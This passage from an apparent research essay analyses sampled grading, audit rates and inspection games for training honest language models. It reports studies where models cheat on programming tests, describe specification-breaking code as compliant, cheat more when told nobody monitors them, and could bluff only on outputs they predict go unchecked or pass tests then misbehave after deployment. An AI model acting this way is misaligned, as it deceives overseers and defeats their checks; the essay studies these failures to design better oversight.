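| Check one counterexample in ten; the others earn 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Draw one program in ten; answers to the others earn nothing | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Check every counterexample and audit one bluff in ten, which then earns nothing | 0.54 | 0.57 | 1.06 |

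Sampling only the counterexamples, and giving the unsampled ones no reward, would cut the reward for honesty by nine tenths and leave the reward for bluffing unchanged. Outputs outside the sample must get no reward whichever verdict they give, or rewarding a random sample loses its advantage.

Rewarding unchecked counterexamples makes the ratio look better, but a working counterexample earns only 0.074 more on average than one that fails, so the reward gives little incentive to improve. On a correct program, a made-up counterexample would earn 0.67 on average, compared with 0.60 for the right answer, so the reward would encourage the model to report bugs that don't exist.

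Sampling whole programs keeps the ratio at 0.95, because it reduces both rewards equally. The average pushes toward improving counterexamples and toward bluffing would both shrink to a tenth of their size. On average, both behaviors should develop more slowly, with neither favored, but chance would affect the outcome more. Chance already mattered when every counterexample was checked. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered within 100 steps, while the other was only 35% honest.

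Auditing the bluffs helps most directly, but it requires a grader that can recognize a buggy program when the model calls it correct. If the grader can, auditing one bluff in ten and canceling its reward raises the ratio from 0.95 to 1.06. The dip could still be deep if κ is large.

Nobody has trained models under the last four schemes, so these figures are predictions from average rewards. The experiments behind them used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and at most a few hundred training steps. They measured how the effects of training spread between problems of the same general kind, so they don't show whether honesty learned on graded programming problems would carry over to, say, ungraded medical advice.

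Another result suggests that a developer could grade more outputs early in training and fewer later. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 with every attempt checked, then cut the ratio to 0.95, measured by the original validity rate. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep falls seen in runs that started at 0.95. They lowered the reward but kept checking every attempt, so whether the same schedule works when the developer lowers the grading rate instead is an open question.

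## Whether models respond to audit odds, and whether they can predict the sample

A model that knows a grader may check its work might weigh the odds of a check before answering, as a person would. It might also guess which outputs the grader will check, and the average rate of checks would then no longer describe the odds for a given output.

### How models weigh stated odds

The agent that was honest only when grading was certain did so because it distorted probabilities. Recent reasoning models seem to distort them less than people do. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between gambles, similar to classic ones from behavioral economics, and compared their answers with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation with that agent's answers was between 0.86 and 1 for three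 reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for people. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounted for most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each model distorts probabilities, on a scale where 1 means no distortion. When the prompt stated the odds, the three reasoning models scored between 0.81 and 0.84, and people scored 0.79. If this scale works like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, a score of 0.81 would make the agent in the earlier example switch from honesty to bluffing at even odds of grading. But the estimates rest on only three basic pairs of gambles, and people scored 0.13 instead of 0.79 in another version of the same analysis. When the models saw a list of past outcomes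 instead of stated odds, the reasoning models scored between 0.99 and 1.

Newer models come closer still to maximizing the average payoff. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a sure number of tokens (points in a made-up game) and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. On their scale, a risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate the average payoff, which would also explain why rewording the question hardly changes their answers. But Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and its switching point moved by up to 1.5 tokens when the presentation changed.

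In a test with larger sums, the four leading models all became more cautious as the stakes rose. Claude Sonnet 5 valued a gamble at 10% less than its average payoff when that average was $10, and 24% less when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6's discount grew from nothing to about 8% over the same range. If models treat penalties the same way, a rare large penalty would deter them somewhat more than a frequent small one with the same average. But every gamble had even odds, so the study can't show how a model treats a 1% chance of a large penalty.

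Other tests found less regular behavior. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the choices of nine models largely followed expected value, but versions of prospect theory fit eight of the models better. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory fit the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, tested five models and found that the wording of a scenario affected how much risk they took.

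These studies test the independence axiom only indirectly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a direct test, which compares a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after the experimenter mixes each with the same third lottery. But the prompts told the model to act as a money-maximizing agent, so a high score would show that the model can follow that instruction, not that it satisfies the axiom unprompted.

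*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models consistently prefer a gamble that offers better chances of better prizes. The agent in the earlier example has the same preference but still bluffs at even odds. The models did worst on a similarly named condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that a third option not affect the choice between two others.

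A model can violate these axioms by distorting probabilities slightly and still choose honesty, as long as honesty earns clearly more than bluffing on average.

### Telling a model that someone will check

A model's answers to written questions can differ from its behavior when it has a task to finish. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used theories from criminology to study both. In 200 written dilemmas, GPT-5.6 never chose an improper shortcut. Ozer and Nti then gave it and other models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. To pass all five, a model had to break the specification or edit the tests, which the prompt forbade. GPT-5.6 broke the specification in 86% of its attempts.

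In half of the attempts, the prompt included a notice that a human auditor would review every change to the files. In a later run, the prompt replaced this notice with a rule that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome.

| Model | Cheated, no notice | Cheated, with notice | Cheated, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
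| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti preregistered their analysis of the first five models. Across those five, the odds of cheating were 40% lower with the notice, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.093 after correction for multiple tests). In an exploratory analysis of individual models, GPT-5.6 was the only one of the five that clearly responded to the notice. No cheating occurred in the 280 attempts made under the rule.

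Two of the models that kept cheating still took the notice into account. DeepSeek considered whether someone would notice in 53% of its cheating attempts, up from 18%, and Qwen did so in 62% of its own, up from 17%. In one attempt, Qwen reasoned that a human auditor should understand why its change was necessary.

That reasoning helps explain why the rule worked better. Under the original prompt, the model was supposed to follow the specification, but its work would be accepted when all tests passed, and it wasn't clear which mattered more. A model that treated passing the tests as the real goal had no reason to expect an auditor to object. The rule removed that ambiguity, while the notice included the threat of a review but no description of what the reviewer would consider wrong. A notice that specified what was prohibited might have deterred more models.

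The experiment also provides little evidence about how models respond to audit odds, because the notice made review certain and didn't mention a penalty. Since certain review had no clear effect on DeepSeek, Qwen or Gemini, a one-in-ten chance of the same review probably wouldn't deter them either. To test whether GPT-5.6 and Kimi follow Becker's rule, an experimenter would have to vary both the stated chance of review and the stated penalty.

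Models respond to audit rules when the prompt states the payoffs explicitly. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models choose between reporting truthfully and withholding information. When a change in the audit rule gave the other option a higher payoff, the models almost always switched to it.

Punishing a model during a task can fail if its instructions encourage the behavior being punished. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one AI agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. The agent was instructed to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict.

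These results don't predict how well sampled grading works in training, where a penalty changes the model's weights whether or not the model was told about it. DeepSeek and Qwen might respond just as well to audits in training, even though the notice didn't change their behavior. GPT-5.6 might cheat less only while the notice is in its prompt.

### When the model can sort its outputs

Both the deterrence argument and the training argument assume that the model can't tell which outputs the accurate grader will check. Suppose the grader checks 10% of outputs, and a bluff gains 1 over honesty if it isn't checked and loses 12 if it is. If the model can't predict the sample, bluffing loses 0.3 on average. But if the grader checks half of the outputs of one recognizable kind, which make up a fifth of the total, and none of the rest, it still checks 10% overall, and a model that recognizes that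 kind can gain 1 from each bluff on the other outputs.

| Outputs | Share of all outputs | Grading rate | Average gain from bluffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, if the model can't sort them | 100% | 10% | −0.3 |
| The kind that the grader checks | 20% | 50% | −5.5 |
| The rest | 80% | 0% | +1.0 |

A model that bluffs on every output still loses an average of 0.3 per output. But a model that can tell which fifth of its outputs will be checked can be honest on those and bluff on the rest, which gains it an average of 0.8 more per output than always being honest. A larger penalty would make no difference, because the model bluffs only on outputs that nobody checks.

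Some predictability is harmless, because with these rewards honesty earns more wherever the grading rate is above one in 13, or about 7.7%. If the model could only tell which fifth of its outputs had an 18% chance of being graded and that the rest had an 8% chance, the average would again be 10%, and honesty would earn more in both groups. The developer therefore needs to know the lowest grading rate among the groups that the model can tell apart.

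This can go wrong without any planning by the model. For example, if expert graders read only English, training would penalize bluffs in English and reward them in every other language. Honesty learned in English might spread to the other languages because the outputs share weights, but the rewards in those languages would discourage it. Giving the graded rewards more weight wouldn't help, because outputs in those languages would have no chance of being graded.

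Under random payment, neither bluffing nor honesty is rewarded on unchecked outputs, so a model that can predict that an output won't be checked has no incentive to make an effort on it.

The model can also influence its odds of being audited if the auditor chooses what to check by looking at the output. The slight bunching of outputs below the audit threshold in the experiment by Wang and colleagues may be an example. Zhang and colleagues studied a more general case, in which a model reports how much each part of its input affected its answer, and an auditor changes some parts to see whether the answer changes. If the auditor checks the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid checks by calling everything unimportant.

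Suppose there are two parts, and changing either one changes the answer half the time. The truthful report is then 0.5 for each. The auditor has enough budget to check one part, using three trials, and the model loses the squared difference between its report and the auditor's estimate. Even a truthful model loses 0.083 on average, because three trials give a noisy estimate. Their formula gives these average scores:

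| How the auditor chooses | Truthful report | Report of zero for both |
|---|---|---|
| Always by the report | −0.083 | 0 |
| Half by the report, half at random | −0.083 | −0.167 |
| Always at random | −0.083 | −0.333 |

If the report alone determines the checks, the model does best by hiding everything. In this example, telling the truth becomes better than staying silent once more than a quarter of the checks are random. An auditor can therefore direct many of the checks toward suspicious or important claims, as long as every claim has a high enough chance of a check that doesn't depend on the report.

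### Tests that a model can't tell from real work

A developer who checks a model only in special tests has a similar problem, because a model that recognizes the tests can also detect when nobody is checking. *Truthgate* (2026) notes earlier findings that models can detect when researchers are evaluating them and can behave differently when they believe someone is observing them.

*Propensities Please* (2026) measured how often models cheated when instructed to maximize their test scores. In one setting, they cheated in 16% of attempts when told that nobody was monitoring them and never when told that a monitor was active. In another, the figures were 39% and 3%. Models didn't cheat when they doubted the statement that nobody was monitoring them.

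Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, modeled how a developer could use such doubt. The developer's AI may be aligned, meaning it wants what the developer wants, or misaligned. The developer can test the AI before deciding whether to deploy it, but can't punish it. A misaligned AI gains *R* by behaving badly after deployment, loses 1 by behaving well, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. If it can recognize the tests, it behaves well in all of them and badly after deployment, so the tests are useless.

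Now suppose that the AI can't remember earlier tests or distinguish them from the real task. Whatever probability γ of behaving well it chooses, it has to use the same one every time. If the developer deploys only an AI that behaves well in all *N* tests, a misaligned AI can expect

γᴺ × [(1 − γ)*R* − γ]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the bracket is what it gets from deployment. Its best choice is γ = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). With *R* = 4, this gives:

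| Tests | Chance of behaving well each time | Chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

An aligned AI always passes, so more tests help to separate aligned from misaligned AIs, which Chen and colleagues call screening. More tests also make a misaligned AI behave better if the developer deploys it, which they call disciplining. No scheme can make this AI behave well more than 80% of the time, because it would then prefer not to be deployed. If the developer gains *G* from good behavior and loses 1 from bad behavior, deploying a misaligned AI can benefit the developer only when *R* is greater than 1/*G*. Otherwise the developer should aim only to screen it out.

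Chen and colleagues proved that screening can still become nearly perfect with enough tests when the AI gets imperfect clues about whether it is being tested, because its occasional mistakes add up. For example, an AI that mistakes a test for the real task 2% of the time, and misbehaves whenever it does, has less than a 2% chance of passing 200 tests. It could misbehave only when it was more certain that the task was real, but then it would also behave well in more of its real work.

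The developer could instead let the AI remember everything and keep the number of tests random. This also works, but only if the developer can commit to the plan. The plan sometimes requires deploying an AI without further tests at a point when a misaligned one would certainly behave badly. A developer free to reconsider would refuse. Tests that the AI can't recognize screen out misaligned AIs even without this commitment.

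### Private benchmarks drawn at random

The company that trains a model can also try to predict which tasks will count. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models an evaluator who scores models on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and a company that wants a high score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no incentive to improve its model on anything else. The paper proposes that the evaluator announce the scoring rule, wait until the company has chosen its model, and then draw a task at random from a private set.

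The company's best response is to train for every task it thinks might come up, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is. It may even train for tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if it believes the evaluator might have them. The more the company's beliefs differ from how much each task matters to society, the worse the resulting model can be for society.

Each round of testing shows the company more of the secret tasks. In one model, the upper bound on the harm from this leakage grows in proportion to *m*/(*m* + *F*), where *m* is the number of tasks the company has seen and *F* is the number that exist. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, the bound reaches half of its maximum after 50 rounds. Revealing one task per round would delay that to round 400, but each score would then depend on a single task and be much noisier. In simulations based on a large set of exam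 questions, the harm kept growing if the evaluator always drew from the same incomplete set, but it peaked and then declined if the evaluator kept finding and filling the gaps.

The company in this model gains by learning which tasks the evaluator never draws. If a trainer draws uniformly from everything an AI produces, there are no such tasks for the AI to identify, however many draws it has seen.

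### Drawing the sample after the output is fixed

The trainer can wait until the model has finished its outputs and then pick some at random, each with an equal chance, as in Christiano's proposal. The prompt then can't reveal which outputs will be picked, and if the outputs come from the model's real work, there is no artificial test for the model to recognize.

A sample drawn late is still predictable if the draw favors certain outputs, for example because the graders read only English. The draw also has to cover every setting in which the developer wants honesty. If the developer samples only training outputs, outputs after deployment have no chance of being checked, and a model that can tell training from deployment could learn to behave differently in each.

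Even a perfectly random sample can't deter faults that the accurate grader would miss. If the grader never recognizes a certain kind of bluff, the model won't be penalized for it even when the grader checks every output, so the model doesn't need to predict the sample.

In Ozer and Nti's programming experiment, a reviewer would have had difficulty judging many outputs from the model's report alone. Before the rule was added, the five models that cheated did so in 467 attempts, and only 30% of their reports on those attempts clearly explained the conflict. Another 22% described code that broke the specification as if it followed it. Some of the rest mentioned the change in neutral technical terms without admitting that it broke the specification, and Ozer and Nti think this wording would pass most reviews. A reviewer who compared the code with the specification could catch these cases, so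 checking each sampled output more thoroughly might help more than sampling more outputs.

When a grader misses a fault, the effect of training on that fault depends on whether the grader also rewards it. Wang and colleagues trained models against two different proxies, neither of which could detect an error that the model had adopted from a user's mistaken suggestion. Neither proxy gave extra reward for agreeing with the user, and after training the models adopted such suggestions about as often as before. Invented details became more common only under the proxy that rewarded them. The other proxy rewarded signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. After training on it, one model invented details in 17% of its answers about nonexistent things, down from 83%, but it also left 67% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. An otherwise accurate grader with the same blind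 spots would create the same incentives.

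## Whether the auditor keeps checking once cheating is rare

The arguments so far have treated the grading rate as fixed, but somebody has to choose it and keep doing the work to maintain it. An auditor who spends an hour on each check and finds two bluffs in a thousand outputs might reasonably consider stopping. However, if unchecked outputs keep their proxy reward, the incentive to bluff returns as soon as the checks end.

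### The inspection game

Game theorists call this an inspection game and have used it to study arms control, tax audits and fare dodging. In Agarwal and colleagues' version, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides whether to check the answers.

Suppose the solver gains an extra 1 from a bluff and loses 5 if it is caught. By Becker's rule, the solver does better by being honest if the auditor checks more than one output in five. The auditor gains 10 for each bluff it catches and loses 1 for each check, so checking is worthwhile only if more than one output in ten is a bluff.

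If the auditor checks everything, the solver is always honest and the checks are wasted. If the auditor checks nothing, the solver always bluffs, and then each check would earn a profit of 9. Neither side can gain by changing its behavior only when both are indifferent, which happens when the auditor checks 20% of outputs and the solver bluffs on 10%. This is called a mixed equilibrium, and in general it is

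audit rate = gain from bluffing / penalty

honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of a check) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

The example sets the cost of a false alarm to zero.

| Change | Audit rate | Outputs that are bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Penalty doubled to 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Cost of a check halved to 0.5 | 20% | 5% |

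Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate and leaves bluffing unchanged. At the old audit rate, the larger penalty would stop the solver from bluffing. The auditor would then find nothing and audit less until bluffing was worthwhile again. Only the auditor's own rewards and costs affect how much the solver bluffs.

Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, suggested that this could explain why many field studies find that harsher punishment doesn't reduce crime, and tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Agarwal and colleagues' summary of this and later experiments reports that harsher punishment did lead to fewer inspections, but offenders also responded to the penalty more than the equilibrium predicts. People therefore seem to behave partly as Becker assumed and partly as the inspection game predicts.

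Two models that learn from each other may never settle at the equilibrium. Frequent audits make the solver more honest, which makes auditing less rewarding. The auditor then audits less, so bluffing becomes rewarding again, and the rates of auditing and bluffing can keep cycling.

### A solver and an auditor trained together

Agarwal and colleagues tried to prevent this by changing the rewards during training. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a Python program for each problem or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. For each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favoring sets that had recently led to good results on held-out problems.

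They called a wrong program a hallucination and measured hallucinations as a share of all the solver's responses, including those where it declined to answer.

| Training | Hallucination rate on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.619 |
| Rewards adjusted during training | 0.286 |
| Fixed default rewards | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 0.622 |

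Each result comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much they would vary if repeated.

Much of the improvement came from declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the final solver to attempt every held-out problem, it failed 58% of the time, so it had probably not become much better at programming. But it had learned when to decline, since its forced answers were wrong on 86% of the problems it would normally have declined. These figures imply that it declined about a third of the problems. This is a gain in honesty because the solver replaced many wrong programs with an admission that it had no reliable answer.

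The result was weaker on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems. The solver's hallucination rate on 400 of them was 0.5675, compared with 0.84 for the model trained with fixed rewards of 0 or 1. But its overall score was worse than both that model's and the untrained model's. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one that the auditor caught scored 0.5, and declining scored only 0.1. A solver could therefore score higher by bluffing and getting caught than by admitting it didn't know.

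The experiment also supports the inspection game less clearly than it first appears. Under the fixed default rewards, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time by round 46. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the auditor had too little reason to check because correct programs had become common. But at the end of that run, the solver was still submitting wrong programs for about 60% of the held-out problems, so the auditor still had many to catch. Another possible explanation is that the default rewards took nothing from the auditor for staying silent about a wrong program, but took 2 for writing an invalid test. Once the auditor went silent, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver lost nothing by guessing.

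Under the fixed rewards of 0 or 1, the auditor stayed active, but the solver got 0 for a wrong program whether or not the auditor caught it, and also 0 for declining. Neither fixed scheme therefore combined an active auditor with a penalty for wrong answers. Some of the controller's eight sets of rewards were stricter, including one that deducted 0.55 for a wrong program the auditor missed. Agarwal and colleagues didn't report a run with that set held fixed, so the improvement may have come from better rewards rather than from changing them. The trainer also ran hidden tests on every program to calculate the rewards, so this was full grading with an auditor added.

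### Paying people to look for rare errors

Human graders also lose interest in checking when they rarely find anything. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarizes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: as an AI system becomes more reliable, it costs more to keep people alert for its remaining errors. A company might even prefer a less reliable system because its staff would stay more alert.

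Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, worked out how quickly the cost rises. In their model, a worker reviews answers from an AI that is wrong with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, the worker catches an error with probability *e*, and the effort costs the worker *e*²/2. If the employer pays *R* for each correct final answer, effort gains the worker

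*R* × *p* × *e* − *e*²/2

The worker's expected pay minus the cost of effort is highest when *e* = *R* × *p*, where *e* is effort, *R* is the pay per correct answer and *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong. To get an effort of 0.8, the employer must pay 4 per correct answer if the AI is wrong one time in five, 80 if it is wrong one time in a hundred, and 800 if it is wrong one time in a thousand. The effort costs the worker 0.32 in each case. Most of the pay is for answers that were already right before the worker checked them.

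Checking a random sample of the worker's answers doesn't help, because most of the sampled answers never had an error to catch. Yin and colleagues proved that the required pay grows without limit under any rule that depends only on how many answers turn out correct, although some rules might slow the growth. They assume pay can't be negative. Charging workers for missed errors would be cheaper for the employer, but few people would accept such a job.

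Their remedy is for the employer to plant wrong AI answers in a random share of tasks and pay the worker a bonus for correcting each one. If one task in ten has a planted error and the bonus is 8, the worker's optimal effort is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost an average of 0.64 per task. A developer could similarly mix known bluffs into the outputs that graders read.

Planted errors also show whether the graders are doing their job. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* studies an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches. A low number could mean that there are few offenders or that the monitor isn't looking. A developer whose graders report almost no bluffs has the same problem, but can check the graders by counting how many planted bluffs they find.

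The remedy fails if graders can recognize planted tasks before putting in effort, because they would then work only on those. Yin and colleagues suggest planting genuine mistakes that the AI made in the past, since these look like its ordinary errors. Graders who only suspect that a task is planted or not still have some reason to work, because any task might be planted. In simulations with survey data, the scheme produced estimates as precise as those from other methods for about 80% less money. But the simulated workers followed the model's assumptions about effort, so the result doesn't show how real graders would respond.

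### Spot checks on the graders

A developer could also have a few trusted experts check the work of cheaper graders. Teachers of large courses use a similar system when students grade one another and teaching assistants check some of the grades. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) models students who grade assignments as "good" or "bad". A student can read an assignment carefully, which takes effort, or make up a grade. Under this form of random payment, a student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and the two grades match.

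Suppose that 30% of assignments are bad, and that anyone who reads one judges it correctly 90% of the time. A student who reads the work will agree with the assistant 82% of the time, and one who always answers "good" will agree 66% of the time, so reading raises the chance of a match by only 16 percentage points. If the reward for a match is worth 20 times the effort of reading, the assistant must check at least 0.05/0.16, or 31%, of grades to make reading worthwhile.

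As bad work becomes rarer, always answering "good" becomes harder to beat. Zarkoob and colleagues showed that the assistant can do less work by letting the chance of a check depend on the grade. For a single student, their model gives the following minimum rates:

| Bad assignments | Same rate for all grades | Rate for "good" | Rate for "bad" | Overall share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 13% | 25% | 17% |
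| 20% | 63% | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| 15% | impossible | 13% | 48% | 21% |
| 10% | impossible | 16% | 71% | 26% |

At 15%, a single rate fails even if the assistant checks every grade, because the reward is too small. At 10%, no reward would be large enough, because a careful student who thinks an assignment is bad would be wrong half the time. Reading the assignment therefore gives the student no advantage over always answering "good".

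Checking "bad" grades more often solves this because only checked grades can earn a reward. A lazy student who always answers "good" then has fewer chances to earn one than a careful student. When bluffs are rare among model outputs, the experts would likewise spend more of their checks on outputs that a grader had flagged as bluffs. They would still check some approved outputs to look for bluffs the grader missed.

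### Whether the auditor can commit to a rate

These schemes work only if the graders believe that the checks will happen, and auditing in the inspection game works only if the solver believes the same. With the original rewards and no commitment, the auditor would check 20% of outputs and the solver would bluff on 10%. Suppose the auditor can instead commit in advance to checking 21%, even if it never finds a bluff. A bluff then gains 1 and loses 1.05 on average, so the solver is always honest.

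Commitment also removes the odd result about penalties. If the penalty doubles to 10, the auditor can commit to checking 11% of outputs and the solver still stays honest. Becker's rule therefore applies to an auditor who can commit. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this kind of commitment leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy. In a later talk on inspections over several stages, von Stengel said that commitment can keep people within the law only as long as inspections remain. A developer who uses up the grading budget before training ends would likewise lose this deterrent for the rest of training.

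An employer who commits to random checks may be tempted to make them ever rarer. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, considers a company that buys code from an AI service. The company can run a rough check for free or pay an expert to review the code. The paper proves that if the company can commit to a review rate and pay any amount for code that passes, there is no best contract with expert reviews, because the company can always save money by reviewing less often and paying more when the code passes. Taken to the extreme, this leaves the supplier with a tiny chance of an enormous payment, a deal that anyone who dislikes risk would refuse.

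They give an example in which good work costs the supplier 1 more than poor work and each review costs the company 1.

| Company's situation | Chance of a review after a good first check | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always reviews | 100% | 6.60 |
| Commits to a rate; a review can only lower the pay | 62.5% | 6.375 |
| Can't commit to a rate | 52.5% | 6.315 |
| Commits to a rate; no limit on the pay | approaches 0% | approaches 6.00 |

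A company can review code at random, even without a binding commitment to do so, if the pay makes it indifferent between reviewing and not reviewing. In the third row, the company pays about 10.5 for unreviewed code. For reviewed code, it pays about 15.9 if the code passes and nothing if it fails, an average of 9.5. The review costs another 1, which brings the total to the same 10.5, so the company has no reason to skip the reviews it has promised.

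This requires payments that the company can adjust. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) studied a regulator who sets pollution standards and can't use payments. Random inspections help her if she can commit to both the inspections and the standards. If she can commit to only one of these, she does best with a fixed rule for which firms to inspect. Ahmadzadeh notes that a promise to inspect at random is hard to enforce in court. If an inspector promised to check one firm in ten and checked none of the first five, nobody could tell whether he had broken his promise.

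Within a single training run, a developer is like an auditor who can commit to a rate of checking. The developer writes the grading rate into the program and a random number generator picks the outputs, so a hundred steps without a bluff don't make the next check less likely. The model also doesn't have to believe an announcement about the rate.

But a program can guarantee only that an output reaches a grader, not that the grader reads it carefully. Human graders may still need planted errors or spot checks. If the grader is a model still in training, its rewards can teach it to stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues propose a safeguard for this case, though their experiment didn't include it. A more reliable judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, chosen after the solver and auditor have finished. Both can then be penalized for a bluff the auditor missed,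 so the auditor can't avoid penalties by staying silent.

The developer's commitment to checking is weakest between training runs, when it sets a new grading budget. If the last run ended with hardly any bluffs, cutting expert grading is an obvious way to save money, and usually nobody outside the company can hold it to the old rate. Ending the checks does no immediate harm if training has also ended, because the model's weights no longer change. But if training continues on a proxy reward that favors bluffs, each update will again push the model toward bluffing, however honest it was when the checks stopped.
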